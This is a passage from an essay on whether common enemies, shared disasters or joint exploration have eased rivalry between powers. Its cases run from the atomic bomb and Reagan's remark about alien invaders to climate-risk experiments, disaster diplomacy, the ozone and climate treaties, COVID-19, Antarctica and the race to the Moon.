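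Bohr put his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. The two leaders gave their answer at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in an aide-mémoire (a short written record of what they had agreed). The copy reproduced in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* bears the date 18 September 1944, but a handwritten note in the margin corrects this to the 19th. Its first paragraph states that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to an international agreement on control and use, "is not accepted". The matter was to remain one of "the utmost secrecy". The second paragraph promises full collaboration between the two governments, for military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat. The third, which the official edition leaves out but Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes, orders enquiries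 into Bohr and precautions against his leaking information, particularly to the Russians. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic project.)

A few days later Roosevelt discussed the subject with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), dated 22 September, records that Roosevelt was worried about whether Bohr could be trusted and how Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, had learned of the project. Bush knew of Bohr's proposal only second-hand. He believed it called for Britain and the United States to control the bomb after the war and keep the peace themselves, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Roosevelt and Churchill, however, understood at least that Bohr wanted an international agreement, since the aide-mémoire specifically rejects one.

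When Germany was still more than seven months from surrender, Roosevelt was already discussing how to keep the British Empire strong, according to the memorandum. Bush understood him to want complete exchange with Britain after the war, apparently on the basis that the two countries would use the bomb "jointly or not at all". Bush thought that such a close partnership, arranged without considering the rest of the world, might lead to very bad relations with Russia. He didn't tell the president this at the meeting because Cherwell was in the room. He said only that he hoped the Russians would join in open scientific discussion after the war.

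President Truman finally mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first successful test. He did not say that it was atomic, and Stalin, who already knew a good deal, showed little interest. The allies began to address international control seriously only after the United States had used the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb, closely based on the American design, in August 1949.

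### What the alliance could and could not do

The Allies needed each other to defeat Germany, but they did not need to be open about the atomic bomb. Stalin's armies would keep fighting whether or not he knew of it, because Germany had invaded his country. Each side could pursue the shared goal while preparing for a later contest with the other. Defeating Germany therefore gave neither side a reason to stop racing, and the same is true of any goal that rivals can reach while racing.

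Fear of the enemy had also helped to start the project. Refugee physicists urged Britain and the United States to work on a bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. A common enemy that could build the same technology gives allies a reason to go faster, and whatever they build will still exist once the enemy is gone.

Coser's first condition fits the pattern of sharing fairly well. Britain and the United States had more in common with each other than either had with Stalin's government, and they told each other much more. Yet even this partnership weakened soon after victory. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park agreement, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off most of the exchange the two leaders had promised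 to continue. The two countries resumed extensive cooperation on nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement, when the Soviet Union was their new common enemy. A common enemy can evidently persuade two powers to share a dangerous technology, but in 1958 their sharing was part of a race with a third power, which is very close to what Sherif had feared.

It is harder to say whether openness would have prevented the Soviet programme. Stalin knew about the American project through his spies and carried on, so an official announcement might have made no difference. But he also learned from his spies that his allies were hiding the bomb from him. A frank approach in 1944 would have given him the same knowledge without that evidence of distrust. Nobody tried Bohr's proposal, so there is no record of it working or failing. This was also only one alliance, between governments that had opposing political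 systems and had been hostile before the war, so its failure to govern the bomb doesn't prove that friendlier allies would fail too.

### Reagan's invaders

Forty years later, President Ronald Reagan imagined a common enemy for the same two powers. He first met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. According to the interpreters' account in the Reagan Library's *Record of the Geneva Summit Meeting with Memorandums of Conversations* (2026), Reagan told guests at a dinner the Gorbachevs gave on 19 November about a remark he had just made to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. He had said that if people learned that aliens were coming on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth, the knowledge would unite them all. He then pointed out that the Soviet counterattack at Stalingrad had begun 43 years earlier to the day, and said he hoped for another turning point.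 The interpreters recorded no reply from Gorbachev at the dinner.

Reagan and Gorbachev also discussed an alien threat in private, by both men's accounts. On 4 December 1985, Reagan told pupils at a Maryland school that he had asked Gorbachev to think how easy their task would be if another species threatened the world. "We'd forget all the little local differences", he said, according to the Reagan Foundation's *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985). In a 2009 interview, quoted by the military news site SOFREP, Gorbachev recalled that Reagan had asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev said he answered "No doubt about it", and Reagan promised the same in return. Gorbachev's version is the best known, but he gave it 24 years after the event.

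Gorbachev's earlier reply, in a speech on 16 February 1987 to a Moscow forum on nuclear disarmament and human survival, was cooler. Belonogov, the Soviet ambassador, had the speech circulated at the United Nations with his *Letter dated 17 February 1987 from the Permanent Representative*. Gorbachev did not dispute that the two countries would unite against an invasion, but he thought "it may be premature to worry" about one. He said it was more important to deal with the troubles already in "our common home", above all the nuclear threat. He also rejected the idea that states must trust each other before they can disarm or start joint projects, arguing that trust came from working on common problems.

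Reagan returned to the theme at the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987, wondering how quickly the world's differences would vanish in the face of an alien threat (Reagan Library, 1987). He then asked whether an alien force was already present, and answered that nothing was more alien to people's hopes than war. By this point both leaders had replaced the alien invader with nuclear war as the common threat. Their own weapons posed this danger, and they could reduce it only by changing what they did with those weapons.

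### Did the idea help end the arms race?

On 8 December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their shared outlook may deserve some credit, because the two leaders' perceptions of the threat changed before the arsenals did. Gorbachev had come to regard nuclear war as the gravest danger and had argued that no country could make itself safe at another's expense. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed roughly twice as many missiles as the United States did, a concession that makes more sense if he no longer judged security by comparing totals. Psychological research also offers some support. *My Enemy's Enemy, My Friend*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that many studies since Sherif's have found that hostile groups like each other more when they face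 a common enemy.

But liking each other did not settle the hardest dispute in their negotiations, over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against missiles, partly from space. Reagan offered to share the technology. At their next meeting, in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously when the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The talks broke down over the plan. A leader gives up nothing by saying he would join his rival against invaders from space, and the rival must still plan for that leader's existing weapons.

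Other explanations fit the timing better. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending to repair a weak economy, and he said in the Moscow speech that Soviet foreign policy was "more than ever before determined by our domestic policy". He also used his power of appointment to promote officials who shared his views, including Shevardnadze and the reformer Alexander Yakovlev, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington. Reagan told the General Assembly that his missile defence plan had greatly improved the prospects for arms reduction. That claim is doubtful, since the plan had helped to wreck the talks at Reykjavik, but American pressure may still have added to the cost of continuing the arms race.

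The treaty became possible when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on missiles depend on limits to the American defence plan. At the Moscow forum, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov argued against this linkage, as he explained in *Of Arms and Reforms*. At the end of February 1987, Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. When Reagan brought up the aliens at the United Nations seven months later, he announced in the same speech that the two sides had agreed on the treaty in principle, so the speech cannot have brought the agreement about.

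The 1985 remarks may have made it easier for the two men to talk. There is good reason to think that a shared fear of nuclear war influenced them both, but much less reason to credit the imaginary enemy. Even after signing the treaty, Gorbachev told Soviet television viewers that it was too early to speak of a fundamental change in relations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gorbo Talk of Better Relations Premature* (1987). He warned that the dispute over missile defence could still stop further progress.

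## Do shared catastrophes bring adversaries together?

Unlike Reagan's imaginary invaders, earthquakes, epidemics and a warming climate are real dangers that rival powers share. These dangers have no aims, so states can unite against them without fighting anyone else, and Sherif's main objection to common enemies does not apply. But each state may be tempted to leave the work to others, as in the earlier flood example.

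### A game that everyone can lose

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people will pay to avert a disaster that would hurt them all. The researchers put students in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing all of that money. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten, and the players were told which risk they faced.

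A player who pays €2 in every round contributes a fair share and keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Paying therefore clearly makes sense only at the highest risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target at that risk, compared with one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

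The groups facing a 10 per cent risk made a reasonable choice, since safety cost more than it was worth. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because those players knew the danger, the target and the deadline, and could have made themselves safe with half their money. The groups that failed came close to the target, so their members contributed most of the money needed and then usually lost the rest of their own. Each player probably hoped that someone else would make up the difference.

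*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a later version of the game in which players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones gave a larger share of their money. In another later version, described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects, though this made no difference to the committed free riders. Governments can talk at much greater length than these players could, which is some reason to expect them to do better.

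### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's players knew that €120 would avert the disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report that groups cooperated well when they were unsure how bad a disaster would be, but not when they were unsure how much effort would prevent it. The two then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down.

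In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had people play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, everyone lost €15. Each player had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would lose money overall.

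Suppose the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys 15, at a cost of €6, the group is safe and each player goes home with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each player goes home with €16. A player who skipped one expensive chip would save €0.95, its price less the €0.05 it pays back. But the group would then miss the threshold and the player would lose €15, so buying the chip is the best choice if the others buy theirs.

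Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 145 and 155, and the group is about to buy 155 chips. If one player skips a chip, the chance of disaster rises by one in ten. That player's expected loss is €1.50, which is more than the €0.95 saved by skipping. If the range is 140 to 160 and the group is about to buy 160, skipping a chip raises the chance by only one in twenty. The expected loss is then €0.75, so the player does better to skip. The other players have the same incentive, and if all ten skip their expensive chips, the group has at most 100 and disaster is certain. Skipping becomes the better choice when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95).

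Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 500 students, with ten groups at each range:

| Threshold | Expected loss from skipping a dear chip | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
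| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row gave themselves at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. Below that row, only one of thirty groups reduced its risk at all, by seven percentage points.

Cooperation would have paid in every row of the table. Even with a threshold between 100 and 200, if all players had bought every chip they could, each would have gone home with €30. Uncertainty about the threshold hardly changed what the group stood to gain, but it turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma by making each player's own contribution matter less. It also made players' pledges unreliable. The players were strangers, so past conflict can't explain why so many broke their pledges.

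*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players contribute more when they face a threshold at an unknown point than when damage increases gradually. But the larger contributions may still not be enough to keep them safe.

The games leave out rivalry between the players. A student who withheld a chip kept a euro, and the others had no reason to fear how she would use it. A state that spends heavily on a common danger has to consider whether its rival will spend less and put the savings into weapons. Real adversaries would probably cooperate less than these students did, unless they have other ways to make each other contribute.

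### Earthquakes, a tsunami and peace talks

The researcher Ilan Kelman has collected cases in which enemies faced a disaster together, a subject he calls disaster diplomacy. *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh*, which he wrote with Jean-Christophe Gaillard and the Humanitarian Practice Network published, concludes that disasters often speed up diplomacy already under way but rarely start it. In the long run, changes of leader, distrust and old grievances matter more than the disaster. A survey published by the Middle East Institute reports no case in which a disaster led to new diplomacy.

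Greece and Turkey, which helped each other after earthquakes in 1999, are the usual example of catastrophe bringing adversaries together, but their governments had begun talks months before the first earthquake, as Kelman and Gaillard point out. That earthquake, on 17 August, killed more than 17,000 people in north-western Turkey, and Greek rescuers went to help. Turkish rescuers went to Athens three weeks later, when a smaller earthquake hit the city. That December, Greece stopped blocking Turkey's candidacy for the European Union. The public warmth that followed the earthquakes probably made it easier for politicians to defend a policy they had already chosen. It did not settle the two countries' disputes over the Aegean Sea, where their fighter jets collided in 2006 and a Greek pilot died.

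The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same disaster struck two countries with civil wars. It killed more than 160,000 people in Indonesia, nearly all of them in the province of Aceh, where separatists had been fighting the government since the 1970s. The two sides signed a peace agreement in August 2005. The rebels gave up their weapons and their demand for independence in return for self-government and a share of the province's natural resources, and the peace has held. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network, however, secret talks had begun on 24 December, two days before the tsunami. An army offensive had already weakened the rebels, and Indonesia had a new president who wanted a settlement. The tsunami then brought foreign governments and aid agencies into a province the Indonesian government had kept closed, and they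 needed a ceasefire to do their work.

In Sri Lanka the tsunami killed about 35,000 people. The government and the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state, had agreed a ceasefire in 2002, but their talks had stalled. Because the Tigers controlled part of the damaged coast, the two sides had to settle who would distribute aid there, and in June 2005 they agreed to set up a joint body. Opponents feared that it would give money and recognition to an enemy the country might soon have to fight, so the relief effort became part of the conflict. A party left the governing coalition in protest, and within weeks the Supreme Court suspended the main parts of the agreement. Full-scale war returned in 2006 and lasted until the army destroyed the Tigers in 2009.

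Kelman's test is strict. Most enemies have talked at some time, so anyone looking for diplomacy with no earlier basis will probably find none. In Aceh, talks had failed for years and then succeeded within eight months of the tsunami, which suggests that the disaster made a real difference. But both parties were already looking for a way out, unlike rivals who still expect to win a race.

### Disasters in the middle of wars

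Kelman's cases are varied and hard to tally. The political scientist Tobias Ide made a more systematic comparison of 36 large disasters that struck conflict zones in 22 countries between 1990 and 2015, which he summarises in *Climate change, disasters and armed conflict*. Each disaster killed more than a thousand people, according to *Briefly Noted*, a review of his book in the journal Ethics & International Affairs. The disaster had no effect on the fighting in 18 cases, while the fighting grew worse in nine and died down in nine. Ide (2023), in *Rise or Recede?*, found a similar pattern in 21 climate-related cases, where the conflict escalated in six, de-escalated in seven and stayed the same in eight.

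The nine cases in which fighting died down are weak evidence that disasters bring adversaries together, because in Ide's account combatants mostly responded to how a disaster changed what they were able to do. The 2010 floods in Pakistan put a fifth of the country under water, and neither the army nor the Pakistani Taliban could easily move troops. The Taliban also received fewer recruits and donations because people had lost their livelihoods. After floods in Assam in 1998, by contrast, the rebels found more recruits among people who had lost their income and blamed the government. Drought in Uganda between 1999 and 2001 reduced the food that civilians gave to the Lord's Resistance Army, which then attacked civilians to take their food.

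Neighbours on opposing sides often helped each other, but this rarely changed what the armed groups did. Fighting increased when a disaster shifted relative power and one side could exploit the change, and decreased when the weakened side's opponent was also too weak to take advantage. Such a lull lasts only until one side recovers, so it is weak evidence that shared suffering reconciles enemies.

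These were also mostly poor countries at war with rebels. Ide found that only countries highly vulnerable to disasters saw any change in their conflicts. The powers most likely to race for a transformative technology are rich and have diverse economies, so an ordinary earthquake or flood would probably not affect their weapons programmes.

### Why ozone was easier than climate

Global environmental dangers last longer than an earthquake, so governments can still prevent some of the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and they later tightened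 it into a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War, and every other UN member eventually followed. The world has almost stopped making CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The United States, then the largest user, had good reason to act even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits to the country, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. These sums cover more than a century and depend on how one values a life. But even if the estimate for acting alone were ten times too high, the cuts would still pay for themselves.

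The legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasted these figures with estimates for climate change in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007). The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had calculated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Estimates of climate damage have since risen and clean energy has become much cheaper, so the gap is now smaller. But each country still pays for its own cuts in carbon dioxide and shares most of the benefit with everyone else.

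Substitutes also mattered. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Refrigerators would still work with a different gas. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, steelworks and farms, and no single substitute could eliminate the emissions from all of them.

The treaty's members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside it. Once most large markets belonged, a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, so joining became the better choice even for governments that cared little about ozone. From 1990 a fund paid for poorer countries to switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg regard the trade restrictions as a deliberate substitute for the natural deterrent countries face when they know where a dangerous threshold lies. Climate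 treaties have no enforcement measure as strong. The European Union began charging for the emissions from producing some imports in 2026, but trading partners object that this is protectionism, and measuring the emissions from making a shipment of steel is much harder than banning a named gas.

Outsiders could also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Such measurements would not reveal a secret weapons laboratory.

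### Climate talks between the United States and China

Climate change is the longest test of whether a shared danger can moderate the rivalry between the United States and China. *A Look Back at 30 Years of US-China Climate Cooperation* (Wang and Bland, 2024) traces their work together from a joint forum in 1997 to a statement agreed at Sunnylands, California, in 2023. Cooperation peaked in November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets after months of private diplomacy. Their announcement helped make the 2015 Paris Agreement possible. In 2014 and 2015, China was also turning reefs in the South China Sea into military outposts, and the climate agreement did not stop it.

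Donald Trump ended the US-China climate dialogue in 2017 and withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement, according to Asia Financial's *US, China 'Narrow' Gap on Climate Finance, Plan Methane Talks*. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and his climate envoy, John Kerry, tried to keep climate separate from other disputes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. In August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended the climate talks for about three months. The rivalry had interrupted work on a shared threat, and it is hard to find a case where such a threat interrupted the rivalry.

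The United States and China also competed over the clean-energy technologies needed to fight climate change. When officials met in 2024, the United States was preparing tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles and complained that cheap Chinese clean-energy products would damage its industry, according to Portal de Angola's *EUA e China procuram colaboração em matéria de clima*. The Chinese envoy replied that efforts to contain China's dominance could slow the fight against climate change. Both complaints had some basis, since cheap solar panels reduce emissions wherever they are installed but also make other countries depend on whoever produces them.

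Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement again after returning to office in 2025, and his government skipped that year's United Nations climate conference in Brazil. The head of China's delegation said there that he believed the United States would return some day, according to NDTV's *At COP30 Summit, China Says US Will "Some Day" Return To Climate*. It had not returned when the next conference, COP31, opened in Turkey on 9 November 2026. The only large American presence there was a coalition of mostly Democratic politicians with about 120 delegates, according to Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. By then the United States had also withdrawn from the underlying climate convention, as ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China* (2026) reports, while China sent its vice-president and several ministers to the conference.

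On 19 November, while the conference was still in session, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced that their countries planned to produce and supply more oil products. Their declaration, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *China, US and Russia agree to boost oil product output, supplies*, presents the plan as benefiting all countries. War in Iran had disrupted supplies, so the three leaders were cooperating against a shortage that voters could already feel, but in a way likely to worsen the slower danger of climate change. ABC News' *China and Russia say they and US agree on UN reforms* (2026) reports that they also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, though this falls far short of limiting weapons.

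Emissions have not followed the diplomacy. China's have been flat or falling for two and a half years, while American emissions rose in 2025, according to Boise State Public Radio's *China and the U.S. are still the biggest polluters* (2026). The Chinese decline came from policies that began about twenty years ago, when the government wanted cleaner city air and more advanced industries. As with the United States and CFCs, a large power did most when it expected to gain from acting alone. This offers little support for the hope that a common danger will lead rivals to restrain themselves together.

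### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19 reached almost every country within months of its discovery and killed millions of people. At first, it led to impressive cooperation among scientists. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and laboratories abroad used it to design vaccines that were ready before the end of the year.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments behaved more like rivals than partners. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020, before completing large trials, and named it Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Rich countries bought far more doses in advance than they needed. India, the main supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, stopped most exports in spring 2021 when its own cases soared. COVAX's target was two billion doses by the end of that year, and it delivered fewer than half. The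 journalists Chris Bing and Joel Schectman reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts to spread doubts about China's vaccine in the Philippines, where many people were dying of Covid-19.

This competition probably also produced a good vaccine sooner than one joint programme would have, because several teams tried different methods. A vaccine developed in one country can protect people in another, so a race for a remedy is less dangerous than a race for a weapon. But the governments could have kept the rival research teams and still shared the doses more fairly.

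The pandemic did little to stop wars. On 23 March 2020 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global ceasefire so that everyone could fight the virus. The Security Council took 100 days to support his call, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether its resolution should mention the World Health Organization. Most of the fighting continued. In *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints*, Ide also studied the pandemic's effects in Iraq, Afghanistan, Nigeria and the Philippines. As with other disasters, the pandemic intensified some conflicts and calmed others, depending on who could take advantage of it.

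The quarrel extended to the WHO. The Trump administration accused the organization of deferring to China and gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave. Biden cancelled the withdrawal, but Trump renewed it in January 2025 and it took effect a year later. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

The remaining members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. No country can yet sign or ratify it, because governments have not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that come from studying them. In May 2026, they extended the negotiations (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). In July, poorer countries were still resisting a system that would have them hand over samples and genetic data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines (Hindustan Times, *No consensus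 among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Richer countries wanted users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously, which would make such a guarantee hard to enforce. The September talks were friendly but ended without consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The negotiators aim to finish by May 2027, after another round in November (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

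Everyone in these talks wants to prevent the next pandemic. They disagree over who will get the vaccines first, and countries with large pharmaceutical industries can expect to be among the first with or without an agreement.

### When a shared danger helps

Across these cases, rivals are more likely to act together when they know what will avert the danger, when it is near, when it threatens them about equally, and when the remedy does not make one of them stronger than the other. Rivals can cooperate without all four conditions. Scientists had not settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, but the United States stood to gain from its own cuts. Certainty matters most when a contribution is worth making only if others contribute too, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

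The nearness of a threat can help or hinder restraint. Climate change has repeatedly lost attention to more immediate problems, while an earthquake gets everyone's attention only after the damage is done. A shared threat would be most useful for encouraging restraint when it is close enough to frighten governments but still avoidable, and such moments may be short.

Shared catastrophes rarely affect adversaries equally. Rich countries could buy vaccines that poor ones could not, and many of the disasters in Ide's study weakened one army more than the other. A government that expects to suffer less than its rival may even see the danger as an advantage.

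The campaign against smallpox came close to meeting all four conditions. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide effort in 1958, and both superpowers later supplied money, vaccine or experts. Doctors knew that vaccination worked, the disease could spread from any country to another, and vaccinating villagers in India or Ethiopia gave neither superpower an advantage. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Yet Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the Soviet Union was producing smallpox as a weapon in the same period. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

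To avert a danger that comes from a technology race itself, rivals would have to hold back the technology they are competing for, which is a less harmless remedy than a vaccine. An equal pause may preserve the leader's advantage, while a limit that lets the other side catch up removes it, so one side will usually think it is giving up power by agreeing.

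## Has exploration ever replaced rivalry?

An agreement to hold back a technology requires whoever is ahead to give up some of their advantage. Exploration looks easier to agree on because it can give every side something it wants. People have hoped it would ease rivalry in two ways. First, nations eager to outdo each other might plant flags and set records instead of building weapons, which could work even if they never spoke to each other. Second, a joint expedition might build trust that extends to more dangerous matters.

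History offers a rough test of both ideas. If exploration absorbs rivalry, rivals should arm more slowly while exploring. If trust spreads from joint expeditions, relations should improve faster after an expedition than they did before it.

### A line through the Atlantic

When Columbus returned from the Caribbean in 1493, Portugal claimed the islands he had reached under an earlier papal ruling, and Castile refused to give them up. The two crowns settled the dispute at Tordesillas on 7 June 1494. They drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, and agreed that Castile could take non-Christian lands to the west and Portugal those to the east.

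The Treaty of Tordesillas worked fairly well between Portugal and Castile because it gave each what it most wanted. Portugal kept the sea route round Africa to India, and Castile kept Columbus's discoveries. But sailors could not yet measure longitude accurately, so when Portuguese and Spanish ships reached the Spice Islands from opposite directions, both crowns claimed them. In 1529 Charles V sold Castile's claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats.

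No other power had agreed to the division, and the people living in the divided lands had no say in it. According to a well-known story, Francis I of France asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. When France and Spain made peace in 1559, they could not agree about the Americas, so they settled orally that French ships could sail there at their own risk. Europeans began to say there was "no peace beyond the line".

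Exploration moved some of the fighting away from Europe without making European powers less willing to fight. American silver helped pay for Spain's armies in the Netherlands. The Dutch took many of Portugal's trading posts in Asia and held part of Brazil for more than twenty years. In 1754 French and British colonial forces clashed in the Ohio Valley, and within two years their countries were at war in Europe as well. The silver, spices and sugar land that explorers found gave their governments more to fight over and helped fund their wars.

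### One scientific year, two results

Antarctica is the best support for the hope that exploration can replace rivalry. By the 1940s seven countries had claimed parts of it, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In February 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

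The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries worked in Antarctica, agreeing that their activities there would neither strengthen nor weaken any territorial claim. The Americans built a station at the South Pole, and the Soviets built one far inland at Vostok. In December 1959 the same twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. It freezes territorial claims, so states don't have to renounce theirs but can't expand them. It also lets the leading members inspect any station at any time without asking permission.

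The research probably helped bring about the treaty. A Chilean lawyer, Julio Escudero, had proposed a standstill on claims in 1948, but governments did not take it up. Ten years later they accepted much the same idea, after their scientists had tried it out. Fear also contributed, because the Soviet Union had said it would keep its stations open after the research year ended, and the Americans preferred a treaty to a scramble.

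The Antarctic Treaty has held for more than sixty years, for fairly clear reasons. Nobody knew of anything in Antarctica worth the cost of mining. The continent was far from both superpowers and gave neither a useful base for attacking the other. Countries that froze their claims gave up nothing they were using, and inspectors could check that stations housed scientists and not missiles. Members have found it harder to agree where there is money to be made. They banned mining in 1991, when no one was mining there, but China and Russia have repeatedly blocked new marine reserves in waters where ships fish for krill.

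The Antarctic Treaty also did not prevent its members from fighting elsewhere. In 1982 Britain and Argentina, both founding members, fought a war over the Falkland Islands, a few hundred miles north of the area the treaty covers. Both continued to observe the treaty during the war.

Both superpowers had also promised to launch a satellite as part of the Geophysical Year, and the Soviet Union did so first, with Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. It used an R-7, a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American politicians concluded that Soviet missiles could reach their country and demanded more missiles of their own. The same research programme, with many of the same governments and much the same ideals, thus helped to demilitarise Antarctica and to speed up the missile race. The most likely explanation is that the rocket was already a weapon, whereas Antarctic research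 stations could not be used as weapons.

### Did the race to the Moon absorb anything?

Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space on 12 April 1961, on a version of the same rocket. Eight days later President Kennedy sent his vice-president a memorandum asking whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate*, 2025). Kennedy settled on landing a man on the Moon.

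The Moon race closely fits the hope that exploration can absorb rivalry. Kennedy wanted a contest for prestige and chose one in which the loser would lose only face. The United States won it without attacking anyone, and the Saturn V rocket that took the astronauts to the Moon was never a weapon. The race might have replaced the wider rivalry if either side had been competing only for admiration.

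But the two superpowers were also competing for security, and the Moon race replaced very little of that competition. The United States had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1961 and 1,054 by 1967. The Soviet Union had more than a thousand by the end of the decade. Each superpower could afford to explore and arm at the same time, and did. Kennedy himself linked exploration to security. At a press conference in July 1963, he said that a Moon flight would demonstrate "the capacity to dominate space", which he thought essential to his country's position, according to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of its first joint flight with the Soviet Union (online copy at Apollo Explorer).

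### Kennedy's offer

Two months after that press conference, Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He had first raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament would have to come first. His last answer reversed the order of events in the second version of the hope. Kennedy thought a joint expedition might lead to trust on weapons, but Khrushchev wanted a settlement on weapons first.

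By September 1963 relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had improved. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and in August they had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* cites the historian John Logsdon, who thinks Kennedy meant cooperation in going to the Moon to be the next step. On 20 September Kennedy told the United Nations General Assembly that the two countries should consider "a joint expedition to the moon", and asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition.

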